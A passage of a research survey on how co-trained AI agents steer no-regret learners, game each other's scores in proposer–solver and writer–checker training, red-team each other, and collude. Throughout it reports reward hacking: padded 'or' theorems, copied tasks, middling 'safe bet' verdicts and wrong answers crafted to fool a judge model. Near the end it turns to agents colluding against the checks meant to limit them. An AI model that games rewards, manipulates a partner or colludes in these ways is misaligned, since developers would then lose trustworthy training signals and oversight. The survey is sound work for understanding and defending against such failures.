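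Deng and colleagues proved that the strategic player can get as close as it likes to V per round against any no-regret learner. It plays its commitment every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Each time the learner responds differently, it loses at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. The theorem excludes games in which the learner has an action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

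A learner led in this way makes no mistake, but it may still score less than it could have. At the concerts, it ends up with 1 point a round instead of the 2 it would get if its friend gave way. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who commits to hunting stag leads the learner to the outcome best for both.

A player can have an incentive to lead even when both players use no-swap-regret rules. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) studied games whose only Nash equilibria involve choosing at random. In almost all such games, at least one learner would do much better by dropping its learning rule and playing its Stackelberg commitment.

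### How a long memory lets a player do better

Deng and colleagues built a small game to show that a strategic player can beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. The strategic player chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, with the strategic player's payoff first. The paper uses a very small number where this table has 0.1:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
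| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which earns the strategic player 2 points. But a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Mid, and the strategic player then loses 2 points. If the strategic player plays Bottom no more than half the time, the learner may choose Right, but then the 2-point losses from Top at least cancel the gains from Bottom. No commitment earns more than 0 on average, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

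A plan that changes halfway does much better. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the best total so far:

| Rounds | Strategic player | Learner | Strategic player earns | Learner's totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

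The strategic player earns nothing in the first 500 rounds. During those rounds, Left builds up a slightly good record and Mid a terrible one, so the learner keeps playing Left. When the strategic player switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds. Mid is now the learner's best response, but it has to make up 500 points first, so the learner moves to Right and stays there until Mid catches up, just as the game ends.

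The plan earns 0.9 points a round, or close to 1 if the 0.1 in the table is made very small. Multiplicative weights shifts between actions more gradually, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it would still give up about 730 points to the same plan.

The learner's regret is zero. It earned 0 in total, and it would also have earned 0 by playing Mid or Right in every round. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 450 points by playing Mid, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round.

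Brown and colleagues showed how to calculate the most that a strategic player could earn against any no-regret learner. In this game the limit is about 1.05 points a round, and the simple plan already earns most of that. They also found games in which no plan earns more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, even though a strategic player could earn more against some other no-regret learners, so having a long memory is a weakness only in some games.

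### Learners that give up no more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that a strategic player can't earn more than V per round against a no-swap-regret learner, apart from an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Across the rounds when the learner played Right, the strategic player's actions averaged out to some mix. If Right was not a best response to that mix, the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action in those rounds. A learner with almost no swap regret was therefore responding almost optimally in each group of rounds, and a player facing an optimal response can't earn more than V.

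As *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains, a no-swap-regret learner in the game above keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid is ahead from the first round. Mid's 500 bad rounds belong to the record for Left, so they no longer protect the strategic player.

Ordinary no-regret learners get the same protection in two kinds of game. In games where the learner has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the learner's regret limits how much the strategic player can win beyond V. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, Hartline's bound for a well-tuned version of multiplicative weights is about 0.04 points a round over 10,000 rounds and about 0.004 over a million. *No Coin Left Behind*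 (2026) shows how a strategic player can win about this much extra in many zero-sum games by planning around the learner's exact update rule.

The guarantees are weak for short games, however. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 point if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner earns a tiny amount, say 0.01, if it answers Up with Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with a swap regret of only 0.005 points a round can give the leader 0.5 points a round. A learner that is still slightly wrong about its own payoffs can therefore give its partner a large gain.

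Hartline calls a learning rule "manipulable" only if someone playing against it can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that does not vanish. This test is useful, but it leaves out much of the steering that a developer might object to. A no-swap-regret learner passes even if its partner leads it to an outcome that is bad for the learner and the developer.

### What the strategic player has to know and work out

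The plan in the worked game relies on knowing both players' payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a strategic player that knows only its own. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, so the strategic player can't tell them apart in advance. Whatever method it uses, some no-regret learner will keep it below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. So without further information, a strategic player can't be sure of reaching even the Stackelberg value against a learner, let alone exploiting it.

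*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that could gain an advantage by behaving as if it had different payoffs. It punishes the strategic player for approaching the player's best commitment, and the player may then abandon that commitment even after receiving correct advice about it. The learner keeps its own regret low throughout.

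A naive learner doesn't hide its payoffs like this, though, and its updates reveal them. Zhang and colleagues showed that the strategic player can steer a learner again if it knows something about the update rule. If a learner with two actions always moves towards the better response to the strategic player's last move, the direction of each change reveals which action it prefers. The strategic player can then search for the mix of its own actions at which that preference flips. If the learner uses a known gradient method with known step sizes, the strategic player can try each of its own actions and work out the learner's payoffs from the size of the changes. Agents trained together usually have standard update rules, so the impossibility result offers them little protection.

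A strategic player may need a very long time to find its best commitment by experiment. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so the player must fill most of that history with one strategy to see the learner's true response to it. Each new test then has to outweigh everything before it. If every test doubles the length of the history, 30 tests take more than a billion rounds. Brown and colleagues proved that in some games the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the same games, a strategic player can find its best commitment quickly against a no-swap-regret learner.

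They also found that the search is much faster against learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of rounds, as online gradient descent does, because these learners forget the past sooner. The long memory that makes a mean-based learner exploitable can therefore also make it slow to lead. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies the more modest goal of finding a commitment that no small change would improve. A player can look for one by gradually shifting its record of past play.

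Even an agent that knows the game and its opponent's learning rule may find the best plan too hard to compute. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that, against an opponent using multiplicative weights, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose average payoff per round is within a small fixed amount of the best plan's. The result holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

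*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to strategic players that can mix their actions. The proof uses games in which the strategic player first builds up the record of certain actions and then profits from them, much as in the worked game. But some of these actions are incompatible, and choosing the best compatible set is a well-known hard problem.

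This offers limited protection. The proofs concern specially constructed games that get larger as the number of rounds grows, and they rule out only plans that are nearly optimal in every such game. A shaper found by trial and error can seriously harm its partner without the best plan. The two-step plan above took almost no computation, and Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for exploiting learners in auctions and contracts.

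With several learners, the strategic player may not even get the Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 point if they coordinate on either of two options. A third, strategic player earns 1 point if they settle on the second option and 0 if they settle on the first. The usual definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that the learners settle on whichever option suits the strategic player, so the value here is 1 point a round. But two no-regret learners may settle on the first option and stay there, leaving the strategic player with 0.

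In a variant of the game, the learners cycle through three outcomes, and the third player loses an average of a third of a point per round, although even a pessimistic version of the Stackelberg value is 0. D'Andrea proposes a lower benchmark that accounts for such patterns and proves that a leader can reach it if the learners have no swap regret. In both counterexamples, the third player has only one action, so it can't influence the others. The counterexamples show that the original benchmark is too high for groups, but they don't show that groups are hard to steer.

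### From small games to neural networks

The plan in the worked example depends on the learner building up a bias against Mid over 500 rounds. Some gradient methods never accumulate such a bias. One is projected gradient descent, in which the learner in that game would adjust its three probabilities directly, taking a small step each round towards whatever would have scored higher. "Projected" means that no probability can go below zero.

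During the first 500 rounds, the learner's probability of playing Mid falls to zero and stays there, however badly Mid continues to do. When the strategic player switches to Bottom, Mid earns 2 points a round more than Left, while Right earns only 1 more, so the learner moves straight from Left to Mid. With a step size of 0.1, the move takes ten rounds. Over the whole game, the strategic player would lose about 1 point a round instead of gaining 0.9.

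Other strategies might still work. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list as an open question whether a strategic player can beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount against projected gradient descent.

A neural network trained by policy gradient resembles neither rule closely. Its last layer usually turns scores into probabilities with the exponential formula that multiplicative weights uses. But an ordinary policy gradient changes each action's score in proportion to how often the agent plays that action. Once an action is rare, its score hardly falls further, so the score doesn't build up a huge deficit. The score also recovers slowly when the action becomes the best response, which gives the partner time to profit. There seems to be no theorem yet on whether this makes such networks exploitable beyond the Stackelberg value.

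Several assumptions of the theory also fail in real training. It assumes payoffs stay fixed, but a developer may change the tasks or retrain the model that supplies the reward. It also assumes a short list of actions, but a language model's action can be a whole page of text. Treating each setting of the network's parameters as an action doesn't solve this problem, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent require a much simpler relation between parameters and payoffs than a neural network has.

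Regret is a poor measure of success when moves have consequences later. If two agents cooperate in every round of an iterated prisoner's dilemma, each has a regret of 1 point a round, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 4 instead of 3. This calculation leaves out the partner's retaliation. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) describes the general problem for games that move between states, where a change in how the players act affects both their immediate payoffs and which states they reach. Hartline adds that in games with private information or several moves in sequence, having no swap regret is no longer enough to limit a strategic player to the Stackelberg value. Negotiations between language models have both features.

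Limited feedback is less of an obstacle. Much of the theory assumes that the learner sees what every action would have earned, but the theorems of Deng and colleagues also cover learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that steers no-regret players towards a chosen equilibrium in games with hidden information, even though the algorithm sees only how each game unfolded. The paper tests it on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the card game. Halving the remaining gap takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method also relies on a mediator that can pay the players, which an ordinary co-trained agent can't do, and it leads players rather than exploiting them beyond a Stackelberg outcome.

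The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained lost more than a no-regret learner could under these theorems. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round in the long run, but the shaper's partner lost nearly every round. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that commits to a strategy, even one with rewards and punishments, can average at most about 3.67 against a partner that responds optimally. This is the Stackelberg outcome, and the shaper exceeded it with an average of 3.96. Both results describe play after training, not the partner's regret over the whole run.

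The partner may have almost stopped trying defection. A no-regret learner that sees only its own payoffs has to keep trying every action. Hartline describes one that plays each of its k actions with a probability of at least ε/k, where ε is a small number, and gives extra weight to the results of rare actions to make up for how seldom it tries them. Ordinary policy-gradient training guarantees neither the minimum probability nor the extra weight.

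## Gaming a partner's score in proposer–solver and writer–checker training

The games discussed so far have fixed payoffs, so a shaper gains only by changing how its partner plays. When language models train on each other's output, developers often compute one role's reward from another role's score, which gives an agent a further way to gain. Training with a proposer and a solver usually repeats four steps:

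1. The proposer writes a task, such as a theorem to prove or a program whose output the solver must predict.
2. The solver attempts the task several times, often eight.
3. A verifier marks each attempt. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, s.
4. Training rewards the solver for correct attempts and the proposer for a suitable solve rate, then updates both.

The two roles can be separate models or one model with two different prompts.

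A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, as long as the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in six of eight earns 0.25. This reward is meant to keep tasks near the limit of what the solver can do. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes a variant, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar reward in a system where one role plants software bugs and the other repairs them.

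The proposer receives its reward as soon as the solver has attempted the task, so these rewards easily meet the credit condition for influencing the solver's score. Training can therefore reinforce anything that moves the solve rate into the rewarded range. The proposer may game its own reward with tasks that satisfy the reward formula but teach the solver nothing. It may also distort the solver's score so that it no longer reflects the solver's ability, or steer the solver's updates.

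### Two tasks with the same solve rate

Equally difficult tasks can differ a great deal in what they teach, as *CompassPlay* (2026) points out. Suppose a solver has only two parameters, and its loss (a measure of error) on the problems the developer cares about falls fastest when the parameters move in the direction (3, 4). The solver succeeds on tasks A and B in two of eight attempts each:

| | Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Direction of the solver's update | Product with (3, 4) |
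|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task A** | 0.25 | 0.75 | (4, 3) | 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 |
| **Task B** | 0.25 | 0.75 | (4, −3) | 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0 |

For a small update, the loss on the target problems falls by about the step size times this product. With a step size of 0.001, training on A lowers the loss by 0.024. Training on B changes the parameters just as much but leaves the loss unchanged. A task with the direction (−4, −3) would make the solver worse at the target problems and could still earn the proposer 0.75.

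The difficulty reward gives the proposer no reason to prefer A. If tasks like B are easier to produce, training will favour them.

### Convoluted theorems

That seems to have happened when Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a proposer and a solver for much longer than earlier studies had. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Both roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. For each target still unproved, the proposer wrote one simpler, related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts at each. The proposer's reward was based on 1 − s, but it received nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% in the batch.

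When the proposer had only this reward, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions with parts joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement can be proved by proving just one of its parts, so the proposer may have been adjusting the difficulty by hiding one provable claim among irrelevant ones, though Bailey and colleagues did not test this. The solver got more theorems of usable difficulty than before, but the extra practice did not help it prove more targets.

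Their remedy was a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each new theorem and doesn't learn during training:

*guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)*

The guide rates each theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide score is zero. The proposer's reward is the guide score times the difficulty reward. A simple theorem with relevance 4, no redundancy and a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the proposer pads the conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses, it earns nothing at any solve rate. With the guide, theorems stayed about as long as the targets and had about as few "or" conclusions.

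The drift was dramatic, but it hurt the solver fairly little. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only just large enough to take seriously, although the guided version was ahead throughout training. Even without the guide, the solver clearly beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

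The solver trained with an adapting proposer also beat one paired with a frozen proposer, even though the adapting proposer partly gamed its reward. The frozen proposer couldn't learn to game anything, but its solver soon mastered the range of theorems it could produce and ran short of useful practice.

The worst version had no guide and never showed the proposer a target. Its proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that produced the "or" theorems also had no guide, so the comparison suggests that showing the proposer a target mattered more than the guide did.

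Here the proposer gamed its own reward and harmed the solver's learning only as a side effect. The solve rates were accurate because Lean checked every proof. The proposer received its reward before the solver updated, so it would have received the same reward from a solver whose parameters never changed.

Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that two earlier systems, STP and Minimo, also had trouble with artificially complicated theorems, and that STP's developers filtered out inelegant ones. Such filters work best on known flaws. Bailey and colleagues read the output of a long trial run, then wrote the guide's rubric to penalize whatever looked wrong. They expect a frozen guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems and suggest training it too. But if the guide learned from the same process, the proposer could influence its scores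 as well.

The solver's training can also disrupt the proposer's. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, CISPO, its answers soon varied little, so it solved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. The solver gained nothing, so this was a failure of co-training, not manipulation.

### Broken tasks and the data gate

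Lean guarantees that a theorem has a definite meaning and that an accepted proof is valid. In other settings, a proposer can write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. *Skill Self-Play* warns that rewarding medium difficulty often leads to such tasks, and it rewards the proposer only for tasks that pass a quality filter.

Suppose a proposer writes a program that prints two items in a random order. A solver that understands the program perfectly will match the recorded output only half the time. Its solve rate is 0.5, so the proposer receives the maximum medium-difficulty reward. The proposer has distorted the solver's score by making a fully competent solver appear to struggle.

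The incentive is even clearer when the proposer also writes the tests that score the solver. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a proposer wrote programming problems with five tests each. The solver's reward was the share of tests its program passed, and the proposer earned 1 point if the program passed some tests but not all. With one wrong test, a correct program would score only 0.8 and the proposer would earn its point. Despite this incentive, the solver in these small-model experiments improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on a set of competition problems, averaged over three runs.

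PAIRED, an older method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses two learners to guard against impossible tasks. The task-setter's reward is the gap between their scores, known as regret. If one learner scores 0.8 on a task and the other 0.3, the setter's reward is 0.5. If the task is impossible, both learners score 0 and the setter gets no reward. The setter is therefore rewarded only for tasks that at least one learner can make progress on. However, the gap does not measure whether a task is worth learning, and the setter gets more reward if the weaker learner stays weak.

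A developer can also reject broken tasks before a model trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared such a filter, called a gate, with changes to the rewards. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. The gate let a program into the training data only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice. Almost anything could enter when the gate was off.

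The researchers rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement, meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. They also varied whether the proposer's reward used the program's true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They then repeated the experiment in a tiny made-up language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer, always a whole number. The ranges below cover both kinds of proposer:

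| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct answers | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

In Python, no reward worked without the gate, and even the agreement reward worked with it. Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training data matters more for stability than how it is scored. Their results in the made-up language limit that conclusion. A solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting accuracy there even without a gate, because the proposer could not write an ambiguous task in that language.

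The Python failures took two forms, depending on the solver's reward. When the solver was rewarded for correct answers, the proposer filled the data with programs whose output depended on factors such as random ordering or side effects. These programs lowered the solver's accuracy, which raised the proposer's reward, so the proposer was distorting its partner's score. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it gamed its own reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct.

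Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues think this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The collapse was probably a by-product rather than the result of steering by the proposer. Although the proposer's reward is highest once the solver is always wrong, it earned its reward for each program before the solver's next update, so training could not credit it with the later collapse.

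When the gate let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on a separate test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate let through 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. An average over several kinds of test still looked normal at 40%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

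Oddly, the same 5% leak did more damage when it started later. The researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced the leak. Test accuracy fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 without it. The exact thresholds may vary from run to run.

A gate of this kind checks only whether a task is valid, so it would have let through all of the "or" theorems that the solver proved, since they were valid. It also doesn't keep the proposer inventive. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving.

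### Paying the proposer for the direction of an update

*CompassPlay* tries to measure usefulness directly. It compares the update that a new task would cause with the update that would most help on a reference set of problems, and rewards the proposer for how closely the two directions agree:

$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g\| \, \|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

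Here g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of its loss on the reference solutions. The numerator is the product in the worked example, and the denominator divides out the lengths of the two gradients. Task A gets a reward of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and task B gets 0. As with the difficulty reward, only tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails are eligible.

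Dividing by length stops the proposer from raising its reward with tasks that merely produce large gradients. A task with the direction (12, 0) has a product of 36, more than task A, but its cosine is 0.6. In single runs, training with the cosine beat training with the raw product by 2.3 percentage points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

This reward trains the proposer to steer the solver's updates. It does not need a long-horizon return, because the gradients estimate the effect on the solver before any update. The steering counts as teaching because the developer wants it and chooses the reference problems. With different reference problems, the same formula would reward the proposer for changing the solver in a different way.

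In the coding experiments, the reference was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs, the method scored an average of 1.5 points higher than the 1 − s difficulty reward on coding tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests. Some of the advantage in mathematics may come from the reference problems, since the difficulty reward did not use them. On the mathematics tests, the difficulty reward (47.7%) did no better than giving the proposer no reward of its own (48.0%, from one run).

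The method went wrong in Lean, where the proposer could see the reference, a theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer wrote a new theorem based on it, and its reward compared the new theorem's gradient with the gradient from the original's proof. Copying the original easily produces almost identical gradients. By iteration 75, 96% of eligible theorems were near-copies, compared with less than 1% by iteration 40 under the plain difficulty reward. In a separate check of the gradient-reward run at iteration 39, 77.5% of theorems differed from the original only in names.

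The copies did point the solver's updates in the rewarded direction, but toward something the solver could already do. The proposer was able to game its own reward because it saw the problem that defined the reward.

To correct this, *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J. J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.98 and a J of 0.95 earns about 0.05. A new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.28. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. The factor misses some near-copies because it compares wording. At iteration 40, 1.5% of theorems counted as near-copies by their raw text, but 4.5% did after the researchers standardised the names.

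The corrected reward reached the difficulty reward's final total of proved targets with 40% less computing time. By iteration 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 for the corrected reward and 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and each was run only once. The uncorrected version, despite its copying, was on average about three targets ahead of the difficulty reward. As with the "or" theorems, the proposer's output got worse much more visibly than the solver's results did.

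SOAR, another 2026 method, measures how much the solver learns by training a copy of it on a group of new tasks and testing the copy on reference problems. It rewards every task in the group with the resulting gain in accuracy. Tasks that copy problems the solver has already mastered should earn little, because practising them is unlikely to improve accuracy on problems it can't yet solve. The method takes extra computing time and distinguishes poorly between tasks. In the version that *CompassPlay* rebuilt for comparison, each step took 16 short training runs and gave 256 tasks only two to four different rewards between them.

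Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95, and SOAR's solver was less accurate on coding after training than before. This is good evidence about SOAR's compute use but poor evidence about how well it trains a solver, because it comes from a single run of a reconstruction that departed from the original recipe in five ways.

Rewarding measured learning doesn't remove the problem entirely. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewarded tutor models for how much a frozen model of a student gained from a conversation. The tutors learned either to teach or simply to tell the student the answer, depending on how the researchers measured the gain.

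### Writers and checkers

A writer and a checker can also fail together. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them. As a checker, the model scored two programs at a time, and the researchers rescaled each score to a value v between 0 and 1. The right answer y was 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The researchers describe two ways this training can collapse.

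In the "safe bet", the checker gives every program a middling score. Suppose its reward is 1 − |v − y|, where v is its score and y is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if not. A score of 0.5 then always earns 0.5. A checker that is right 70% of the time would average 0.7 by giving only scores of 0 and 1, so the safe bet is not the best policy for a checker with any skill. But if half the programs are correct, a checker that can't yet tell which ones are correct averages 0.5 whether it guesses 0 or 1 or always answers 0.5, so the reward gives it no incentive to stop playing safe.

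Singh and colleagues therefore reward the checker only when its score is within 0.2 of the right answer. The safe bet then gets 0, while confident guesses still average 0.5. When they left out this rule in a version of the training that scored programs one at a time, the model wrote much worse programs. A checker that makes the safe bet is gaming its own reward, and the damage presumably spread to writing because both roles share parameters.

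In the "empty solution loop", the writer produces blank or obviously wrong programs, which the checker easily marks wrong for a high reward. Suppose the writer solves a hard problem 10% of the time, and the checker earns 0.6 on average when judging its genuine attempts. Their combined reward is 0.7. With blank programs, the writer earns 0 and the checker earns 1, which raises the combined reward to 1. This writer would distort the checker's score and hold back the checker's learning, as would a writer of proofs that are trivial to grade.

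It is less clear that training would reinforce blank programs. The training objective adds the two roles' rewards together, but the update for writing appears to use only the reward for correct programs. If so, the checker's reward could not directly reinforce a blank program and could affect writing only through the shared parameters. Singh and colleagues report no measurements of the loop, so it is best read as a plausible warning. The risk would be much greater if a developer rewarded the writer directly for the checker's accuracy.

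Their fix is to train the checker only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. This removes the reward for pairs of blank programs, but also means the checker never practises on pairs in which both programs are wrong. With both fixes, joint training improved the model's first attempts by 2.7 to 8.7 points on three coding tests, compared with training it only to write.

A writer can also exploit a checker's unintentional mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using a model's own verdicts as the reward, with no answer key. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The writer raised its reward by finding wrong answers that looked right. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of these wrong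 answers.

Training the checker alongside the writer may not correct such mistakes. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

### Why attackers can improve defenders

Scoring one role by another's failures can also work well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past safeguards, and a defender, which answers them. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses on these judgements.

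Qwen2.5-14B, one of the five models trained, initially gave harmful answers to 16.9% of the disguised harmful requests in one test. Self-play reduced this to 8.0%, while training the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 12.2%. Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% under self-play.

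The attacker lowers its partner's score and changes what the partner learns, and training reinforces the attacker's behaviour because it lowers that score. This still doesn't count as manipulation, because the designer built the attacker to expose weaknesses. When the judge is right, each success is a real failure of the defender, and training on that failure helps fix it. By contrast, a proposer whose reward is 1 − s can succeed when the solver fails for reasons unrelated to any useful skill. The attacker's reward also becomes harder to earn as the defender improves, just as winning at chess becomes harder when a rival improves.

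Opposed rewards also remove the incentive behind the empty solution loop, because an attacker that sends trivially easy requests raises the defender's score and lowers its own.

With opposed rewards alone, the defender could win by refusing everything if every request were harmful, so half the requests start out harmless. Suppose the defender earns 1 point for a harmless answer, earns 1 for correctly refusing or complying, and loses 1 for each mistake. Always refusing earns 2 points on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, an average of 1. Telling the two apart earns 2 every time. The attacker gets a separate reward for keeping each request's original intent, since otherwise it could turn the harmless requests into harmful ones. Even with this reward, the attacker trained against a frozen defender kept the original intent only about 60% of the time.

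The remaining weak point is the judge. An attacker could benefit from requests that the judge mislabels, which would distort the defender's score much as an ambiguous program distorts a solver's. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scoring the result with WildGuard. Safety still improved, including on tests with entirely separate judges, so it is unlikely that the gains come only from exploiting one judge's mistakes. They could still depend on mistakes that several judges share, which Zhou found to be common in mathematics.

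## How agents learn to collude with peers

Developers set agents to compete or to check each other's work so that each limits what the other can get away with. This stops working if both agents do better by going easy on each other. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents but defeats the purpose of having them compete or check each other. When companies' pricing software colludes, it defeats the purpose of competition law.

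Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure the damage to the designer's purpose. Let F be the designer's objective, x* the choices that all the agents make in normal operation, $x_S$ the choices of a group of two or more agents, and $x_{-S}$ everyone else's choices. The group is collusive to degree Δ if

$$F(x^*) - F(x_S, x_{-S}) \geq \Delta$$

The formula alone would also count two agents that made the same innocent mistake as colluding, so showing collusion also requires evidence that the agents coordinated and gained. The definition in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) requires that the colluding agents' payoffs rise while the other participants' payoffs fall.

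AI agents have colluded in very different situations. Pricing algorithms learned to collude through parameter updates, while language models learned to do so in context during long interactions. Other language models agreed to collude without learning anything first. The pricing experiments are the closest to co-training because each agent updates on the other's behaviour, but their learners are far simpler than language models.

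### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. With two firms and the experiment's standard costs and demand, profits per period work out as follows:

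| Prices | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price (1.47) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price (1.93) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm charges 1.66, rival charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that undercuts a rival that charges the monopoly price earns an extra 0.075 for one period. But if the rival's response forces both firms to the competitive price for just one period, the firm that undercut loses 0.114 compared with keeping its price unchanged, so even a short punishment can make a single price cut unprofitable.

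Each firm used Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action. The algorithm chose among 15 prices and based its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period, so it kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had just charged, using the profit it earned and the estimated value of what could follow. It sometimes tried a random price, but less often as training went on.

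The algorithms ended up charging somewhat less than the monopoly price but much more than the competitive one. When one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew but was still substantial with three or four.

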